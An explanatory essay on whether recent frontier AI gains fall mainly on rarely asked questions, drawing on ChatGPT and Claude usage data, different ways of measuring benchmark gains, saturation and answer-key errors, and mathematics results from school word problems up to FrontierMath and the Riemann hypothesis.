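# Uneven capability gains in frontier AI models, and whether they fall on rarely asked questions

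## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, edit prose, write software and operate other programs. Most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers replace their best models several times a year, and the most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models. Researchers track their progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

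Recent frontier models have improved greatly in mathematics, cybersecurity, and finding and fixing software bugs. But many people who use chatbots for ordinary tasks, such as getting advice, looking something up, or editing a letter, say the answers have hardly changed. One possible explanation is that models have improved mostly on questions that few people ask.

*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, a TIME essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), gave an early and clear version of this explanation. Lovely pointed to a set of doctoral-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest of them. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts, and in December its successor o3 did better still. On SWE-Bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from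 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely argued that most people would not notice these gains because they do not do graduate-level science. They would notice that chatbots still invented facts and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would judge the whole technology by such errors. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely also withdrew a June 2024 judgement that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4.

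The companion post and the first version of the essay also cited a study of materials scientists as evidence that AI was already speeding up research. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has no confidence in the study's data or findings, and TIME has removed the reference. The argument about visibility does not depend on the study, but Lovely's suggestion that the unseen gains were already benefiting science is weaker without it.

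In September 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen divided questions differently in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress*. He wrote that the best models already answer a wide range of queries nearly perfectly, so those answers cannot improve much. Some of these questions have a plain answer, such as the number of r's in "strawberry". Others, such as the meaning of life, are too loosely posed for any answer to be much better than the present ones. Progress continues on hard, concrete problems in the biosciences or olympiad mathematics, but he expected it to take years to reach daily life because clinical trials and drug approval are slow. He predicted that users would complain, mostly wrongly, that progress had failed them.

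Lovely and Cowen agree about the hard questions but disagree about the everyday ones. Lovely described everyday answers as still full of mistakes, which leaves much room for improvement, while Cowen described many of them as finished. If Lovely is right, small gains on everyday questions would mean that developers have neglected those questions or failed to improve the answers. If Cowen is right, the gains would be small because developers have already succeeded.

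OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made much the same claim as Cowen a month earlier. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he told reporters that models were still improving rapidly but had "already saturated the chat use case". He said this over dinner, a week after a poorly received product launch, and offered no measurements. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) asked whether a model that can settle Erdős conjectures (problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) is any use to someone who wants a taco recipe. Raffel compared models to airliners, which stayed at the speed of the Boeing 747 because supersonic flight cost more than the saved hours were worth. He assumed that models are improving and questioned how much the gains are worth.

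In *Is AI Progress Stalling?*, the economist Arnold Kling makes the complaint as a user. He had read that AI was much better at mathematics, but wrote, "I don't have math problems to solve". He could think of nothing he was doing with AI that he could not have done two years earlier. A lawyer who commented below the essay disagreed, reporting better drafting and a new "game changer" every six months. They could both be right, since they ask AI for different things.

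Some of the disappointment may be unrelated to which questions people ask. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports an observation by Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, that many people let a single session with ChatGPT's free version define their view of AI. Someone who has never tried a newer model has no evidence about gains on any kind of question.

### Field, difficulty and rarity

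The explanation runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

- **The field claim:** gains are larger in some subjects, such as mathematics, than in others, such as writing.
- **The difficulty claim:** gains are larger on harder questions, whatever the subject.
- **The rarity claim:** gains are larger on questions that make up a small part of what people ask.

These terms are easy to confuse because a research-level proof fits all of them. Other questions fit only some. What to do about a failing marriage is a common question, but it is hard because the answer depends on two people, one of whom is absent from the conversation, and nobody can check it against an answer key.

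Some rarely asked questions are easy, such as those about an obscure date or figure. In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. Anyone can read the answer, 21,982, from the right page of the census tables. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, and kept giving wrong numbers when Evans named the source, supplied the document and explained where to look in it. Few people will ever ask this question, and the model failed at it even though it could do much harder things, so rarity by itself doesn't guarantee a good answer or a large improvement.

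A developer's own priorities can provide evidence for the field claim. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing after choosing to concentrate on technical abilities. Writing is an everyday use, and in this case it got worse. Altman also hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark that chat had little left to gain.

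### Level, gain and usage

A model's level on a task is how well it does the task now. Its gain is how much better it does the task than an earlier model did. A chatbot can be excellent at spelling but have gained nothing in two years, and it can be poor at reading census tables even after a large gain.

The usage share of a kind of task is the fraction of all messages that belong to it. With tasks numbered by *i*, usage shares *u* that add up to one, and gains *g*, the average gain that a user meets is

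$$G = \sum_i u_i \, g_i$$

The overall gain is the sum of each task's gain multiplied by its share of usage. Basic information search is the most frequent chatbot use among American adults, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), so even a modest gain there raises the total a good deal, while a very large gain on a task with a tiny share barely changes it.

The shares depend on whose use is counted. Mathematics has zero weight in Kling's own sum but would have more in a mathematician's. The shares also change over time, because people start to hand over work once a model can do it, so a sum that uses last year's shares misses those new uses. They also don't reflect value, since a message that leads to the repair of a hospital's software counts as much as one that asks for a synonym. Measuring how much value the gains have created requires replacing *u* with each task's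 share of total value, which is much harder to find.

### Headroom and saturation

Headroom is the distance between a model's present score and the best score possible on a task. A model at 95% can gain at most five points, and fewer if the best possible score is below 100%, as it may be. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found documented quality problems in 40 of them. Such problems include wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and test material that had leaked into training data.

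A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues require that the top models' scores be statistically similar and that they be close to the highest score shown to be achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation.

To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. To reduce the effect of test size, they by default compute the uncertainty as if the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is about 0.89, which they class as high. By this measure, 29 of the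 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

The index rises when scores are close together, wherever they fall on the scale. If the same two-point gap lay between 32% and 30%, the index would be 0.97, higher than before, although the models would be failing most of the questions. A high index alone therefore doesn't prove that models have mastered a task. Akhtar and colleagues also found that tests with more questions tended to be less saturated, so part of what looks like a plateau comes from tests too coarse to separate the models. Models can still fail questions on tests that the field has retired. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and its *rip classic benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

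### How to measure a gain

Which of two fields gains more from a new model can depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 65% in one field and from 90% to 95% in another. The first field gains more in percentage points, 15 against 5. But the new model removes half of the errors in the second field, where the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and only 30% of the errors in the first, where it falls from 50% to 35%.

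Log-odds are another common choice. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Going from 50% to 65% raises the odds from 1 to 1.86 and the log-odds by 0.62. Going from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19 and the log-odds by 0.75, so it is the larger gain in log-odds even though it is the smaller one in percentage points.

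The comparison can reverse again. *Universal scaling law* (2026), a study that relates benchmark results to the scale of training, uses a version of log-odds that first subtracts an accuracy floor, such as the score expected from guessing. If both tests were multiple-choice with four options, that floor would be 25%, and the gains would be 0.83 and 0.77.

| Measure of gain | From 50% to 65% | From 90% to 95% |
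|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 30% | 50% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Rise in log-odds, with a 25% guessing floor | 0.83 | 0.77 |

This is an old problem in measurement. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, ask what justifies saying that a rise from 30 to 31 degrees on a thermometer and a fall from 45 to 44 are changes of the same size. Ranking things by warmth requires only an order, but comparing the sizes of changes requires a scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences, and someone has to justify that scale. In psychology, *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the related point that two influences on a probability can add up on one scale but appear to interact on another. A new model's gains in two fields can likewise be equal on one measure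 and unequal on another.

The choice affects the difficulty claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a simple model in which a task has *T* steps, the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake fails the task, so the chance of success is *p* to the power *T*. If *p* rises from 99% to 99.9%, success on a one-step question rises by 0.9 percentage points, which hardly anyone will notice, while success on a hundred-step task rises from 37% to 90%. The underlying improvement is identical, and the two gains are similar in log-odds (2.3 and 2.8). So success on long tasks can rise sharply while success on short ones seems not to change, even if the developer has favoured neither. Real tasks fit this model less neatly because an AI can often notice and fix a mistake, but the direction of the effect still matters when comparing a chat answer with a day's programming.

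Percentage points are the natural unit for the average gain *G*. They measure how many more of a person's questions get a good answer, and they don't depend on a theory of ability. The share of errors removed suits someone who has to find and correct the mistakes. Log-odds suit a researcher who wants to compare underlying ability at different levels and can defend the scale. On some tasks, no measure will match the improvement a user feels. Evans, for example, had no use for a census figure that was more likely to be right, because he would still have had to look it up to check it.

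### What would count for and against the claim

The cleanest test of the rarity claim would give the same older and newer models common and rare questions from the same field, of about the same difficulty. If scores on the rare questions rose more, rarity would matter apart from difficulty. If the difference disappeared once difficulty was equal, people would have been mistaking an effect of difficulty for one of rarity.

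Benchmark designers choose questions for reasons other than how often people ask them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where frontier models matter most, and they remark that many tasks already don't justify the price of a top model. This selection makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it also means that published gains will cluster in demanding fields partly because people measure them there. A lack of reported gains on ordinary tasks may only reflect a lack of tests.

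Large gains on specialised tasks, with small gains on ordinary tasks where models still have plenty of room to improve, would support the form of the claim that troubles people most. If the gains on ordinary tasks were small because models had no room left to improve, that would support Cowen's view that the pattern is real but the complaint about it is mistaken. The claim would be weakened if people in blind comparisons clearly preferred newer models' answers to everyday prompts, or if models had made large gains in work that many people do, such as office documents. Obscure facts are a useful check because they are rare but not hard to understand. If models have improved little on them, something other than rarity is driving the gains in mathematics and code.

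## What people ask chatbots

Identifying rarely asked questions requires a count of what people ask. The main public count is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message at random from each. The sample included only personal accounts and excluded users under 18, people who had not logged in, deleted conversations, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages.

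Without reading the messages themselves, the researchers used a program to remove personal details, then a language model to place each message in one of 24 categories, such as translation or how-to advice. They grouped these categories into seven topics. The model also read up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, since a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone. To check the method, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The labels agreed well, but people who agree to share their conversations may not ask the same things as everyone else.

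Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance was the largest of the three and includes tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. A runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan to suit their own fitness wants practical guidance. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

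Specialised work was much less common. Over the whole period, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%. Tutoring accounted for 10.2%, more than all three combined. The 3% overstates how often people ask for advanced mathematics, because the category includes any calculation, such as a household budget. It may also miss some mathematics, since a pupil's request to have algebra explained could count as tutoring. Cybersecurity has no category of its own. A request to find a weakness in a program would probably count as programming, and a question about passwords as advice, so the paper can't show how common security questions are.

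These categories describe the kind of help a person wants, and other ways of sorting give a different picture. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by subject, using conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 shared by a panel of US volunteers. A category's share depends heavily on how researchers define it. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations, but the figure was 22% when the researchers instead ran a classifier that looked for health in every conversation and included emotional support.

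A common category can also contain very rare questions. Evans's question about elevator operators in 1980 would count as a search for specific information, one of the most common uses of a chatbot. Usage shares by category therefore don't measure how unusual or difficult individual questions are.

### How the mix has changed

OpenAI has continued the count in a public dataset, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which extends it to September 2026. The table compares the latest shares with those in the 2025 paper. It leaves out two smaller topics, self-expression and messages that fit nowhere else.

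| Topic | July 2024 (2025 paper) | July 2025 (2025 paper) | September 2026 (Signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | about 20% |
| Multimedia, mostly images | 2% | 7% | 8.8% |
| Technical help: programming, mathematics, data analysis | 12% | 5% | 4.6% |

The last column is not exactly comparable with the others because OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and recalculated the earlier months (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The recalculated series is the better guide to the trend. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all 24 of its spreadsheets. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of messages and technical help from 13.5% to 4.6%,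 while multimedia rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. Practical guidance hardly changed and has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Looking things up now has about the same share as writing, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026), though it has grown less than the earlier figures suggested.

In the same data, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of all ChatGPT messages. Work messages in the United States have also become less technical. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that working with computers fell to 6.7% of these messages in September 2026, while giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. The largest activity was making decisions, at 21.6%.

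New users explain only part of the shift towards non-work questions. ChatGPT's users are now older, and more of them have typically feminine first names. But when Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by sign-up date, they found that the earliest users had also shifted, at almost the same rate as everyone else.

A topic's share of messages can fall while the number of messages about it rises. People sent ChatGPT about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later. If technical help was 12% of the first total and 5% of the second, it grew from roughly 54 million messages a day to 130 million, while other kinds of use grew much faster.

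### What the ChatGPT figures leave out

OpenAI's figures cover the free version of ChatGPT and the subscriptions that individuals buy. They exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read, write and test code over many steps). OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the dataset "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases", and adds in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex is probably shifting technical work towards coding agents. So the fall in technical help shows that programming has become a smaller part of chat, but not necessarily of what people do with AI overall.

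Anthropic publishes a series of reports on the use of its model Claude, called the Economic Index. In February 2026, coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, according to The Decoder. In the March report on these data, Anthropic (2026) describes coding as moving from the chat site to automated work through its API, which other programs use to send requests to a model. In an older edition, coding already made up a larger share of API traffic (44%) than of use on the chat site (36%), according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Since its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) has published separate monthly results for conversations and the API, which should make the move easier to follow.

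Programming makes up a larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's, but Claude has fewer users. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. If there are ten ChatGPT messages for every Claude message, and programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 35% of Claude messages, then it accounts for 7% of the combined total. This figure is rough because the shares come from different dates and the companies classify use differently. It suggests that programming is a minority of chatbot use even with Claude included, and that most of the uncertainty is about the work people give to agents.

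### Rare by messages, large by cost

Message counts ignore how much work each request takes. One could instead weigh each task by the tokens it uses. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word, and they are a fair guide to computing cost. If a kind of task has message share *u* and uses *c* times as many tokens per message as the average of all other tasks, its share of tokens is

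$$\frac{u\,c}{u\,c + (1-u)}$$

Technical help makes up 4.6% of messages, so *c* would have to be about 21 for technical help to account for half of all tokens. That is plausible if agents are included, because an agent may read many files, run tests and revise its work before it answers one instruction. But the actual figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of ChatGPT's token use comes from a small group of heavy users, let alone from particular tasks.

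Use can also be measured by working time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The ratio is a poor guide to typical use, because few workplaces will resemble a company that builds the agents. But it shows how much work agents can do from a modest number of instructions. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

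Weighting tasks by what people pay, instead of counting messages equally, would raise the share of technical help. ChatGPT had about 35 million paying subscribers in July 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, and more than 700 million weekly users, so about one user in twenty paid. Their subscriptions brought in at least 70% of OpenAI's revenue, and much of the rest came from businesses. Paying users also seem to use ChatGPT more for work. In September 2026, according to Rijo, about three-quarters of messages on the free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, the cheapest subscription. Technical help is about twice as common in work messages as in messages overall. These figures don't show how much the technical share would rise.

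Price is a poor guide to value when most people pay nothing. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate comes from experiments in which people's choices revealed how much they valued AI. If it is roughly right, free advice and editing are worth a great deal, and a ranking by revenue would leave out most of that value.

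In a poll of American adults for Epoch AI, 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it that week to look something up, 32% for writing, 30% for advice and 18% for a technical task. Technical work made up only about 5% of ChatGPT's messages, so better answers to technical questions may reach a larger share of users than of messages.

Weighting capability gains by how many messages or people they affect is the best way to explain why many people notice little change, since users judge a chatbot by the answers they get themselves. But these weights are a bad choice for deciding whether the gains matter, because better programming could be worth a great deal even if only one message in twenty concerned it.

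### When better answers bring more questions

Some questions may be rare because models used to answer them badly. People who get useless answers stop asking, and they may start again when a new model does better. If so, a developer that improves its model's performance on a rare task can make that task common.

Pictures are the best example of use growing after a new capability is released. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages by June 2026, after the company released a new image model in April. But the share had already reached about 7% in the summer of 2025, so the 2026 model can explain only a small part of the rise from 2%. An earlier image tool provides stronger evidence. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia messages peaked sharply in April 2025, after that tool came out, and that their share stayed well above its old level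 once the peak faded. Curiosity about a new feature could explain the peak, but it is less likely to explain a year of continued use.

The choice of date changes the size of the average gain. Suppose a new model raised the share of good answers to multimedia requests by 40 percentage points. This would add 0.8 points to the average gain across all messages with the July 2024 weights, and 3.5 points with the September 2026 weights. The same improvement in technical help would add 5.4 points with the old weights and 1.8 with the new ones. The 1.8-point figure is probably too low, because some of the people who benefited most now use agents, which the count leaves out.

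People also ask for things that models do less well. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to classify whether users seemed satisfied, based on their next message. Multimedia had the worst result of any topic, with 1.7 good exchanges for every bad one, followed by technical help with 2.7. Yet multimedia use was growing quickly. It seems that the new tools had become good enough to try, and that people wanted pictures enough to put up with many failures.

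Across all topics, the ratio of good to bad exchanges rose from about three to one in late 2024 to more than four to one by July 2025. Everyday answers could have been improving, but the rise could also reflect the growing share of requests for information and advice, which tend to get better ratings than requests to produce something. User reactions are also a weak test of accuracy, because people who rarely check answers are unlikely to notice that a newer model makes fewer mistakes. Only 19% of the political conversations that Rutgers University studied contained any reaction to an answer, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%.

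Usage also changes as people get used to chatbots. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured how widely each participant's conversations spread over different topics. The spread grew steadily over time, which could be because people were getting used to the tool, but it also rose markedly after the release of GPT-4o, a more capable model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. This count is cumulative, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if someone tried each new task once and gave it up. The same users were sending 50% more messages a day, which is better evidence that they had found more uses for ChatGPT.

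Poor answers are a less convincing explanation for why people rarely ask about advanced mathematics. Many people want pictures and began asking for them when ChatGPT could make them, but few have a theorem to prove, however good the model is. Kling remarks that he has no mathematics problems to solve, and the same is probably true of most users. Programming is a less clear case. People who can't write code have no bugs to fix, but they may well want a small program for their own use once a model can build and repair it without help. If many do, they will benefit from better debugging when they make a request they would not have made two years earlier.

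## Mathematics

Mathematical questions range from everyday arithmetic to problems that only a few specialists understand. Researchers have built tests at each level of difficulty, and models have mastered them roughly in order, from school exercises to research problems. By 2025 models had little left to gain on the easiest questions, and the large gains since then have been on questions that almost nobody asks.

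### School and competition problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems. In a typical one, a girl sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the pupil has to find the total. The arithmetic is easy, but a solver has to choose the right steps and carry them out in order. Pupils, parents and people splitting a bill ask questions like this.

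In 2021 even the largest models did badly on these problems. Cobbe and colleagues improved the results by having a model write many solutions and training a second model to choose the best one. Scores then rose quickly, from 8% for GPT-3 in November 2021 to 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 99.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to CodeSOTA, a site that collects published results. Part of the early rise came from prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step, which greatly improved their performance.

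Competition problems are much harder, although they need little mathematics beyond what schools teach. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for students who did well in an earlier round. A problem from 1986 asks for the largest whole number *n* for which *n*³ + 100 is divisible by *n* + 10. The solution depends on a rearrangement:

$$n^3 + 100 = (n+10)(n^2 - 10n + 100) - 900$$

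The product on the right is always divisible by *n* + 10, so *n* + 10 must also divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, which gives *n* = 890. Anyone can check these steps, but few people would find the rearrangement.

The MATH benchmark draws its problems from the AIME and similar contests, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. The best score rose from 6.2% when the benchmark appeared to over 90% by early 2025 (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025). On the AIME, models reached or approached the human baseline in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

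Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, must write full proofs. Google's AI scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 its Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Outside the contests, few people besides talented teenagers and their coaches bring such problems to a chatbot.

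### Research-level problems

By 2024 the older tests barely separated the best models, so Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a collection of new, unpublished problems. The leading models at first solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

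The QbitAI reporter henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, writes that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4. Each spent weeks on a small research project in their own field and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest ones take days.

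FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model scored about 5%. All models together had solved three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the current 43 problems private, and solving 40 of those 41 would give a score of 97.6%.

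These scores come from two versions of the test. While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it expected. Epoch AI used two language models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians review each one. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. On the original version, a model could lose points for a correct answer because the answer key was wrong, so part of the later rise comes from better marking.

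But the revision can explain only a small part of the gain. It left 31 problems unchanged, and at launch all models together had solved at most three of those, or about 10%. GPT-6 Astra must have solved all but one or two of them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the older Tier 4, along with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 and 55% on the 20, although the samples were too small for the difference to mean much.

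Another weakness of marking only the final answer is that a model can find the right number without understanding why it is right. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. According to henry, Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

### Open problems

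Unlike a benchmark problem, an open problem has no known answer. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics were still on Paul Erdős's problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It also gives a very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 in computing costs per result.

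The results included a theoretically faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, and a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, called quasi-Riemann. Six weeks later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, which had been open for 167 years.

The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many primes there are up to *x*, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function:

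$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, it follows that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

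where the π on the right is the usual constant. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula puts the error below 1.1 million. The proof adds nothing to that particular case, because computers had already counted those primes. They had also found more than ten trillion zeros, all of them where Riemann expected. But no amount of counting could rule out an exception further on, and the proof rules it out for every number.

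According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after working together for about six weeks. The generalised hypothesis extends the original to a wider family of functions and implies it. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, dates the result to 20 November and adds that Alpöge used internal versions of Claude. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

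The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines, so to be sure of the result, a reader only has to confirm that the final statement is the right one. Members of the Lean community compiled the code independently, and it passed. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take about 16 years. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they do not yet understand the argument well enough to explain why.

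Models still fail on most open problems. OpenAI got the 372 results by giving its model about 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%. Announced successes vary in how much computing and human help they involved. To compare models fairly, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models the same 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

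None of this changes what a chatbot can do for most of its users. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. For example, he does not expect anyone to use the faster Fourier transform, because the speedup is so tiny. He still thinks that complaints about usefulness misunderstand mathematics, because people tend to find applications for new ideas once they understand them. If he is right, people who never ask a mathematical question may eventually benefit from the results, though not through better answers from a chatbot.

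### Homework and household sums

Models had almost no room left to improve on the sums most people ask about by the time they reached research-level mathematics. The best GSM8K score on CodeSOTA rose only from 99.2% in August 2025 to 99.7% in March 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose by more than 90 percentage points between July 2025 and September 2026.

Earlier gains on school problems were larger, but they add little to the average gain across all messages. Calculations make up about 3% of ChatGPT messages. GSM8K scores rose by about seven points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If answers to all calculation messages had improved as much, the average would have risen by 0.2 points. Even if every tutoring message had also been a school mathematics problem, the average would have risen by less than one point.

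The exact room for improvement on GSM8K is hard to measure because the benchmark contains errors. In one example from Vendrow and colleagues, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer shares 40 more cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are then in eight stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty. The researchers put the error rate at about 5%, but they counted 27 faulty questions in a sample of 300, which is 9%. Models can still score above 99% because they can often guess the intended meaning of a faulty question. At that level, a higher score may reflect better guessing as much as better arithmetic.

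Stanford HAI gives a much higher figure, reporting that 42% of GSM8K questions are invalid. It seems to misdescribe its own chart, which is labelled "Precision@50". This measure normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that are faulty. If so, reviewers found that 21 of those 50 were faulty, and the 42% doesn't apply to the whole test.

Some of the gains on everyday problems are real. Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions from 15 older tests, including GSM8K, and found that on most of them no model from January 2025 answered every question correctly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* recounts a 2024 finding by Apple researchers that adding an irrelevant detail to a school problem could lower a model's score by up to 65%. A standard GSM8K score doesn't measure this weakness, so models had more room to improve on everyday problems than their scores suggested. Models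 also haven't mastered everything that children learn in primary school. In the Stanford HAI report, the best model read clock faces correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people.

Many pupils want more than a correct answer from AI. In SIAM's *M3 Challenge 2025* (2025), a student survey linked to a mathematical modelling contest, pupils could choose up to two reasons for using AI for mathematics. About 47% chose understanding a subject without a tutor, 29% checking answers before handing in work, and 20% help with homework. A more accurate model helps the pupils who check answers. The larger group, who want to understand the subject, need clear explanations, which GSM8K can't measure because its scoring counts only the final number. Explanations may have improved considerably since 2023 without affecting the scores.

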